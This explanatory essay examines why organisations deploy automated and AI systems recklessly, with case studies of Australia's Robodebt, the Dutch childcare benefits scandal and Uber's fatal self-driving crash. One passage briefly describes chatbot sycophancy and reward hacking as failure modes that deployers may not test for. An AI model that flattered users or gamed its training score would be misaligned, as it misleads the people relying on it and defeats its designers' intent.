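# Why organisations deploy AI systems recklessly and cause harm

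## What reckless deployment means and how those who do harm are sorted

An organisation deploys an AI system recklessly when it knows of a serious risk to other people and goes ahead without a good enough reason. Welfare agencies, car companies, retailers and AI laboratories have all deployed systems that harmed people, and inquiries, courts and journalists have tried to establish what each organisation knew beforehand. What it knew affects which remedy is suitable, because a fine may restrain a company that saw the danger and wanted the revenue but does little to prevent harm by an agency that bought software nobody on its staff could judge.

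### Deployment, developers and deployers

Deployment means putting an AI system to use where its outputs or actions can affect people or live systems. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, and a "deployer" as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than private purposes. A bank that rents a chatbot from a software firm is usually just a deployer, while a laboratory whose engineers use its own model is both developer and deployer.

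Deployment includes use inside the laboratory that built a system, though people tend to picture it as a product release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. They separate it from development, when the tool exists but does no operational work yet. Internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools over many steps) change code or start training runs, which no outside customer would be allowed to do. An internal agent with an internet connection can also harm people outside the company. Yet outsiders see almost nothing of internal use, as Kwon and Casper point out, because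 a system that only employees touch generates no user reports or press coverage.

### One launch, several degrees of blame

Suppose an electricity company buys a system that decides which customers with unpaid bills to disconnect. The law forbids the company from cutting off homes with life-support equipment, and the company keeps a register of them. One night the system disconnects a registered home, and a patient on a ventilator dies.

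The harm was deliberate if managers set the system up to drive such customers away. The launch was reckless if the operations director had seen trial results showing that the system misread some old register entries, but launched it anyway to meet an end-of-quarter deadline. It was negligent if nobody had checked the system against the register, though any competent utility would have. The company was unlucky if it had checked every entry and had a clerk confirm each disconnection, but a previously unknown kind of fault defeated both precautions. An observer who saw only the disconnection and the death could not tell which of these had happened.

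Criminal lawyers have a more exact vocabulary. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US legislatures, uses four states of mind in place of older words such as "maliciously". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching text, ranks them from most to least blameworthy as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. People act purposely when the harm is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position. A negligent person should have been aware of such a risk but was not, and that failure must also be a gross departure from reasonable care. Illinois law defines recklessness in almost the same words, in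 *720 ILCS 5/4-6*.

In the electricity case, "deliberate" therefore covers both purpose and knowledge. The company acted with knowledge but without purpose if it didn't want to harm its patients but had test results that made it practically certain some of them would lose power and be harmed. Recklessness differs from negligence mainly in awareness of the risk, since the risk can be just as large and the lapse just as gross in both. A single email showing that the company knew of the risk can therefore move a case from negligence to recklessness.

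The ranking affects court rulings. In *Borden v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held that an offence requiring only recklessness does not count as a "violent felony" under a federal sentencing law (American Law Institute, 2021). In her plurality opinion, Justice Elena Kagan took her definitions from the Code and treated reckless and negligent people as less culpable because their fault is too little concern about a risk.

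The definition covers only "unjustifiable" risks. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter, who held that taking even a substantial risk need not be reckless when it serves a proper purpose, as in surgery. The same reasoning applies to software. A diagnostic tool that misses one tumour in ten might be defensible in a district with no radiologist but not in a hospital with six. To show that an organisation was reckless, one must therefore produce the warning and also ask what the organisation stood to achieve by going ahead, who would benefit, and whether it had a safer option.

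Some organisations avoid confirming faults they suspect. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. A manager who strongly suspects a fault therefore gains little protection by cancelling the test that would confirm it. The Code's definition of recklessness does not clearly cover a manager who senses that a launch is dangerous but never thinks through what might go wrong. Legal scholars have called this opaque recklessness.

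Most organisations that cause harm with AI face regulators or civil claims rather than prosecutors. Civil negligence has a lower threshold: an organisation need only fail to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable actor would have noticed, even if the lapse isn't gross. The Code's "person" can be a corporation, but it is far from obvious what it means for a corporation, let alone a learned system, to be aware of anything.

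### Cipolla's four types

Carlo Cipolla, an economic historian at Berkeley, sorted people who do harm differently in his 1976 essay *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*. He asked whether an action helped or harmed the person who took it, and whether it helped or harmed other people.

| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Intelligent | Bandit |
| **Actor loses** | Helpless | Stupid (also when the actor merely gains nothing) |

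The essay is satire, so nobody should take as findings its claims that the share of stupid people is the same among blue-collar workers and Nobel laureates, or that people are born stupid much as they are born red-haired. Its method of comparing gains and losses is still usable. If x is the actor's gain and y is everyone else's, with losses as negative numbers, a "perfect bandit" takes exactly what others lose, so x + y = 0. A thief who steals £100 and does no further damage is an example. Cipolla thought most bandits cause losses greater than their gains, and he included generals who cause mass casualties for the sake of a medal. An organisation that saves a modest sum on testing and ruins thousands of people has x + y far below zero, which puts it close to the border with stupidity. He judged the stupid more dangerous than bandits, partly because bandits want something, which makes them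 predictable to their victims.

Cipolla sorts by outcome, while the law sorts by state of mind, so their classifications can differ completely. If the electricity company saved £200,000 in wages and paid nothing for the death, it is a bandit in both the deliberate and the unlucky version. If the family later wins £3 million, the company becomes stupid, though nobody there has made a new decision about the launch. Had no registered home fallen behind on its bills that winter, the same reckless launch might have lowered the company's costs and its customers' tariffs, and would count as "intelligent". The table therefore helps to show who bore the losses from a launch, but not who was to blame.

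### Why organisations launch anyway

Neither scheme explains why an organisation decides to deploy. Most explanations involve incentives, competence or oversight, and all three can apply in a single case.

Incentive causes are pressures or rewards for deploying, such as a deadline, a savings target or a rival's release. They are strongest when somebody else bears the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, observes that AI developers currently carry only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists gave anonymous ratings over three rounds. They judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments,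 regulators and standards bodies. These ratings are expert opinion rather than a measurement of how firms behave, but they describe a familiar hazard, in which people make decisions that mainly harm others.

Competence causes arise when an organisation cannot judge or run the system. It may never have carried out external validation, which means testing a system on data from the place where it will be used, by people other than its makers. It may also not know how learned systems typically go wrong, and so will not test for those failures. For example, a chatbot can show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A system trained to maximise a score can raise it in a way its designers did not intend, which engineers call reward hacking.

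Oversight causes are failures by those inside or outside the organisation who are meant to check or stop the system. Saeri and colleagues split responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). A safety reviewer may have the obligation but lack the capability if her only power is to write a memo.

The same gap in the record, such as a test that nobody ran, can point to any of these causes. If the budget shows that a manager cut the test to keep a launch date, the cause was an incentive. If the test plan never listed it and staff later testify that they had not heard of such a test, the cause was a lack of competence. If a reviewer whose job was to demand the test signed the approval form without asking about it, oversight failed. The useful evidence is therefore internal messages about deadlines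 and warnings, bonus terms, budgets, dated test records, and testimony about who could have halted the launch and whether anyone tried.

Messages written before the harm generally deserve more weight than testimony given after it, when witnesses have reputations and legal positions to protect. The messages still need to be read in context, since a plaintiff's lawyer will quote the worst line of a long thread. They often come to light only when a court or an inquiry compels an organisation to hand them over, so the well-documented cases are skewed towards organisations that were sued or investigated.

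### How danger comes to look normal

Sometimes an organisation runs a serious risk without anyone making an identifiable decision to do so. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for how departures from a safety rule come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed yet. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986. All seven crew died. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the events that led to the disaster. NASA knew of a problem with the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers applied a fix after each flight, and as the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Hours before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers,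 under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. The earlier safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. This was the programme's 25th flight, and a vehicle with a 1-in-25 chance of disaster on each flight would still survive 24 in a row about 38 per cent of the time.

Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find misconduct, but concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the decision to launch was a mistake. She told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". This matters in law because people who have talked themselves out of seeing a risk no longer consciously disregard it, so normalisation moves a case from recklessness towards negligence. A fresh warning, like the one the engineers gave, moves it back towards recklessness.

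Whether a warning has any effect depends on safety culture, an organisation's shared habits of looking for, reporting and acting on hazards. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, identifies two causes besides schedule pressure. Knowledge was divided among parts of NASA that tended towards secrecy, and staff played down or explained away test results they did not want. What happened to the last employee who brought bad news, and whether anyone changed a plan because of it, are better signs of such habits than a written safety policy, which would not show them.

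Many deployers rely on a person to watch the system and step in. Automation complacency is the decline in that person's attention when the system usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people using an imperfect decision aid miss what it misses and follow it when it is wrong, and found that training and instructions did not prevent it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation, which is when a safeguard matters most. An organisation that gives one busy employee the job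 of catching rare errors should expect that employee to miss some. The employee may indeed have been inattentive, but people above her decided to depend on her attention.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. This hindsight bias is a particular danger when judging harmful launches, because nobody investigates the ones that went well. Vaughan herself at first saw "amoral, calculating managers" when she read the official report on Challenger.

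Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a launch was reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 launches are careful and carry a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, while the other 100 are reckless and carry a 5 per cent chance. On average, nine careful launches and five reckless ones will cause serious harm. Most of the harmful launches are therefore careful ones, although each reckless launch is five times as dangerous. The other 95 reckless launches cause no serious harm, and the people behind them will probably conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

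To avoid hindsight bias, we should judge a decision on the information its makers had at the time, including warnings that came to nothing. An engineer's objection to a fatal launch is weaker evidence than it seems if he had objected to every launch for three years, but strong evidence if it was his only objection and he put it in writing with test results attached. We can also use documents from the time to check the excuse that nobody could have seen the harm coming.

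## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits system

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare payments it claimed to have overpaid. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, a method government lawyers had doubted before the first bill went out. Over much of the same period, Dutch tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats or debtors over their childcare benefits. Artificial intelligence played a part in the Dutch case, where a self-learning model helped choose which claims to check. Robodebt used fixed rules and no machine learning, though commentators often cite both as failures of artificial intelligence.

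### How averaging produced a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their wages each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which covers an investigation into six people involved in the Robodebt scheme, describes how officials compared the two. The department took a person's annual wages from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year, and checked the result against what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded money back.

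A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no wages while on benefit. Her annual pay would be 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. She would then seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefit. If, for simplicity, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight, the department would calculate that it had overpaid her (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = A$400 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$5,200, although she actually owes nothing.

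Averaging also understates her income in the months she worked, but that doesn't help her, because she drew no benefit then. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, which people who claim benefit for part of a year usually haven't had.

In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Holmes found that officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and that when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was sound. Averaging was legitimate if a recipient confirmed that her pay had been regular.

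Income averaging became routine under Robodebt. Reviews went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to disprove debts with payslips that were sometimes five or more years old. In a 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than was assumed in the budget. The department used averaging when people did not respond, even though this was poor evidence of a debt, since a letter may have gone to an old address or reached someone too ill to deal with it. Across the three financial years from 2017–18, the department used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated.

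### The savings and the first legal advice

The idea came from the department's compliance branch, whose staff were under growing pressure by 2014 to carry out more reviews. Ministers and officials regarded social security as a dependable source of savings. The promised savings were about A$1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or roughly A$1,150 a review. Carrying out that many reviews depended on moving the work online. Holmes concluded that the government could not have made the promised savings without averaging. Objecting to averaging therefore also meant objecting to a figure in the budget.

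The first mistake came from a lack of competence. In June 2014 the branch wrote that legislation was no barrier, citing a provision that permits averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials who made the claim were not lawyers, and Holmes found no evidence that they knew at the time that the planned use was unlawful. That year the department also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. The comparison doesn't establish how large the differences were, but the department had a clear reason to stop and find out.

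The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had the expertise that Human Services lacked. A lawyer there advised internally that a debt derived from "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the law. The exhibit list of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the advice to 18 December 2014, six months before the scheme started.

Several senior people received the warning. On 16 January 2015 an official at Social Services strongly advised Serena Wilson, one of its deputy secretaries, against the proposal, and she later agreed that the legal advice he described was unequivocal. Four days later Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD." The next draft of the brief for the minister no longer mentioned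 new legislation or used the words "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning". Holmes thought that Human Services had dealt with the legal problem simply by deleting the reference to it.

Social Services had part of the warning restored. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief stating that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative", as quoted in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*. The brief did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason, but it showed him that officials thought the plan unlawful without a new Act. He therefore had grounds to ask why later papers no longer mentioned the need for legislation.

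### What Cabinet and the Ombudsman did not learn

The proposal went to the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March 2015. It did not mention averaging and stated that "there would be no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it along with the rest of the budget package.

Holmes found that Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the document was misleading and stayed silent. She also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the new anti-corruption commission. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled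 the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that Campbell, Morrison and the other two had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions in its private hearings are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) maintains that the outcome of the anti-corruption inquiry clears him of misleading Cabinet. That inquiry, unlike the Royal Commission, had to decide whether particular people's conduct on particular occasions met a statutory definition of corruption, and it did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. A minister can fail to ask about a missing legal warning without being corrupt, but that failure is still relevant to how a government came to do something its lawyers had advised against.

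The best chance to end the scheme came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry after heavy public criticism. The summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet traces what happened next:

- On 16 January officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the 2014 advice.
- Social Services then obtained a second opinion from one of the lawyers who had written the first. It approved averaging as a "last resort". Holmes found that it was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced the lawyer.
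- On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging. Holmes concluded that Wilson decided on 23 February to withhold the 2014 advice.
- The Ombudsman's office had meanwhile obtained Morrison's signed brief from Human Services and asked about the legislation it mentioned. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice, with an explanation that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet its concerns. Human Services had made no such adjustment.

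In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. He had relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services, who had not asked whether his department held legal advice about this. For the next two years ministers and officials answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report. This helped them more than having no ombudsman would have, because they could present their own officials' assurance as independent confirmation.

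### Why the scheme ran until 2019

Holmes thought the government should have dropped or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Staff had also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. Human Services paused parts of the programme, renamed it and added a manual step before staff used averaging to calculate a debt. The manual step did little good because the person carrying it out applied the same unlawful method.

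The departments had several chances to stop. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews individual benefit decisions, ruled that averaging was too weak a basis for a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but it kept averaging other recipients' income. The consultancy PwC, hired to help with the scheme's operation, nearly finished a critical report but never delivered it. Holmes concluded that this was Campbell's decision. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services unwelcome draft advice on averaging. The department paid the firm but left the advice in draft, and debts continued to go out for more than a year.

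Litigation eventually forced the government to act. In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and within days Human Services recalculated it. Holmes found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. In March the department's new head, Renée Leon, persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a passage about legality from a follow-up report, telling him that the legal position was "not uncertain". Later that month government solicitors advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning. The government took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General, and he delivered his opinion against averaging on 24 September. The responsible minister learned of the opinion on 29 October and announced on 19 November that the government would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

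The savings target helps explain why the scheme began, but it explains less well why the scheme continued for its last two years. By then officials knew it would never deliver the promised savings. They had overestimated the number and size of the debts, and had to hire many temporary staff when the online system failed. But every month of averaging added to the sum the government would have to refund if it admitted the error, and to the number of officials who would have to explain their earlier assurances. Holmes also described a culture in which people were afraid to deliver bad news. The department never gave its head a written brief on the disappointing 2015 pilot, either because she preferred to hear the results orally or because her staff were afraid to send one.

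These events fit recklessness better than negligence. Normalisation of deviance may explain the conduct of junior staff who said the department had "always" averaged income, but it cannot explain why officials who had read the legal advice removed mention of averaging from a brief.

### Who paid

Published counts of the people affected by Robodebt vary. Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the government raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

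The harm was not only financial. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and Holmes was confident that there had been other such deaths. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew that at least two families linked a relative's death to the scheme, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had taken and cancel the remaining debts, and it settled a class action. News reports value this first settlement at between A$1.2 billion (The New Daily) and A$1.8 billion (iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*). Most of either figure is refunds and cancelled debts. The compensation paid in 2022 was about A$112 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

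The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the inquiry had shown how much officials knew, and obtained a second settlement. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, comprising A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average payment will be about A$3,800. The newspaper puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme fits Cipolla's definition of stupidity rather than banditry, because it was meant to save a billion dollars at the expense of benefit recipients but harmed them and lost money too.

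### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents had to pay part of their childcare bill themselves. They received childcare benefit in advance and settled the account after the year ended. The benefits office, a branch of the tax administration, read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share could lose the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of her share might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount instead.

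Politicians demanded tougher checks after news broke in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs had claimed Dutch benefits for people who did not live in the country. The cabinet paid for extra anti-fraud work on the understanding that it would recover at least as much as it cost. This created an incentive similar to Robodebt's savings target, but it applied to the investigators' own budget. A team that found little fraud would have failed to justify its funding, and a large recovery counted as a success even if the family had not cheated.

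The same year, the office began using a risk classification model. Its developers trained it on past claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim a score for the risk of error. Its inputs described the household, its income and the childcare it claimed, and included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Staff then examined the highest-scoring claims by hand. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International criticised the fact that these reviewers were not told why a claim had scored highly. Without that information, a reviewer starts out suspicious of the family and cannot test whether the suspicion is justified.

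Officials also used nationality without using the model. After suspecting fraud by some Ghanaian applicants, they pulled the records of applicants with Ghanaian nationality as a group. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the office's handling of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held details of about 270,000 people. In both cases one public body was paying another, so the fines are unlikely to have deterred anyone much, and the publicity probably mattered more.

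An internal lawyer had warned the benefits office too. In 2014 the office had stopped payments to more than 200 families who used a single childminding agency in Eindhoven. In March 2017 the lawyer, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo concluding that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers set her advice aside, and members of parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. Unlike the Australian advice of 2014, her warning came after the families had lost their benefits. It is therefore strong evidence that the office refused to repair the damage, but weaker evidence of what officials knew when they caused it. The Dutch Ombudsman was also harder to deflect than his Australian counterpart. In August 2017 he published a report criticising the treatment of these families and calling for compensation.

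In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It held ministers, parliament and the administrative courts responsible along with the tax administration. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. The state has since promised wrongly treated parents at least €30,000 each.

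### How much depended on a learned model

Amnesty puts the model near the centre of the scandal and calls its use of nationality racial profiling. The parliamentary committee gave more weight to the all-or-nothing law, the judges who upheld it, and the investigators who treated every customer of a suspect agency as a probable fraudster. The Eindhoven case supports the committee's emphasis because it began with officials' suspicions about the agency, not with the model's high scores for individual parents.

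An example with invented numbers can separate the effect of the model from that of the law. A family's expected loss is the chance that the office selects its claim for review, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer finds fault, multiplied by the sum the office reclaims. Suppose the model raises a foreign parent's chance of selection from 2 to 4 per cent, reviewers find fault in a quarter of the claims they examine, and the office reclaims €10,000 each time. The expected loss doubles from €50 to €100. If the office reclaimed only the €200 in dispute, the loss would still double, but from €1 to €2. In this example the model accounts for all of the discrimination, but nearly all of the financial ruin comes from the law, under which the office reclaims €10,000 instead of €200.

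Amnesty is right that the model mattered, particularly to parents who faced extra checks because they were not Dutch. A self-learning system can also entrench this pattern, because the office finds more errors among the families it checks more often, and those errors become training examples. But even without the model, families selected for checks would have faced the same demands. Most of the financial harm to families seems to have come from the law and the officials who applied it.

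Robodebt supports the same conclusion. It harmed more people than the Dutch scandal, with a method simple enough for anyone to check by hand. The lawyers who looked at income averaging in 2014 understood it well enough to object, so opacity was not the problem. Computers added scale by letting the department pursue hundreds of thousands of people without first asking whether each one had been paid evenly through the year.

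A rule that covers only machine learning would not have covered Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a legal framework for all automated government decisions, with a way for people to have decisions reviewed, published business rules and a body to audit the systems. It also recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to Cabinet with the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman.

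Progress on regulating automation has been slower. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a bill that the Australian MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026. The bill would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision, explain the grounds and guarantee a right of review. The House has not yet passed it. The article also reports a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, about a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who visit them are not allowed to correct the result.

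## Self-driving cars at Uber and Cruise

Uber and Cruise both ran self-driving cars on public streets with software that could not handle a pedestrian in an unexpected place. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators of the Uber crash focused on how the company tested its cars. Cruise lost its California permit partly because of what it failed to tell officials after the crash.

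### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software's classification of her changed.

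| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
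| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 350 feet away. Software needs to compare several of an object's positions to predict where it is heading, but Uber's discarded the earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each reclassification, it treated Herzberg as a new object and had no earlier positions from which to calculate her speed. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed she would move as that type of object usually does, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane meant travelling along it. It never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

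Uber had also not designed the system to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The system might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never identified her as one. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met jaywalkers, and its staff training course used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation.

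### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

When the second had passed, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

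Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. This worry had some basis, since in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another driver had hit the Uber car from behind. But Uber had also capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Starting from no braking, the car would need 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, longer than the time that remained when the software recognised the danger. For a hazard the software recognised this late, Uber was relying almost entirely on the operator.

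The Volvo had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could both detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

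Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. By December 2018 Uber had moved its own radar to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking would take priority. The two companies could probably have made these changes before the crash.

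### The operator and the empty seat beside her

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person and had the driver take the notes on a simpler tablet. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies kept two people in the car, and Fortune (2019) named Cruise as one of them.

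Rafaela Vasquez, the remaining operator on the night of the crash, was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and kept looking down for five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

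Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but that explains only part of what she did. She started streaming a programme at 9.16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had already decided not to watch the road properly. Dozens of uneventful trips may have made that decision seem safe to her.

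Uber knew that some of its operators were using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Every test car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the recordings of the operator in the fatal Tempe crash. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the car, who would have been best placed to report her.

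### Safety culture and Arizona's rules

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations had that duty as well as running the tests. The unit applied its drug-testing policy so loosely that nobody tested Vasquez even after the crash, although her supervisor had come to the scene.

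The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as a contributing cause. Signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. However, the central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after her death.

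Arizona did very little to check Uber's plans. A 2015 executive order let companies test self-driving cars without applying to the state. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing with a person in the car to follow existing laws but added no other safety requirement. Companies testing empty cars had to submit a written statement, but the transport department had no process for verifying it. So no state official had asked Uber how it would keep a lone operator attentive.

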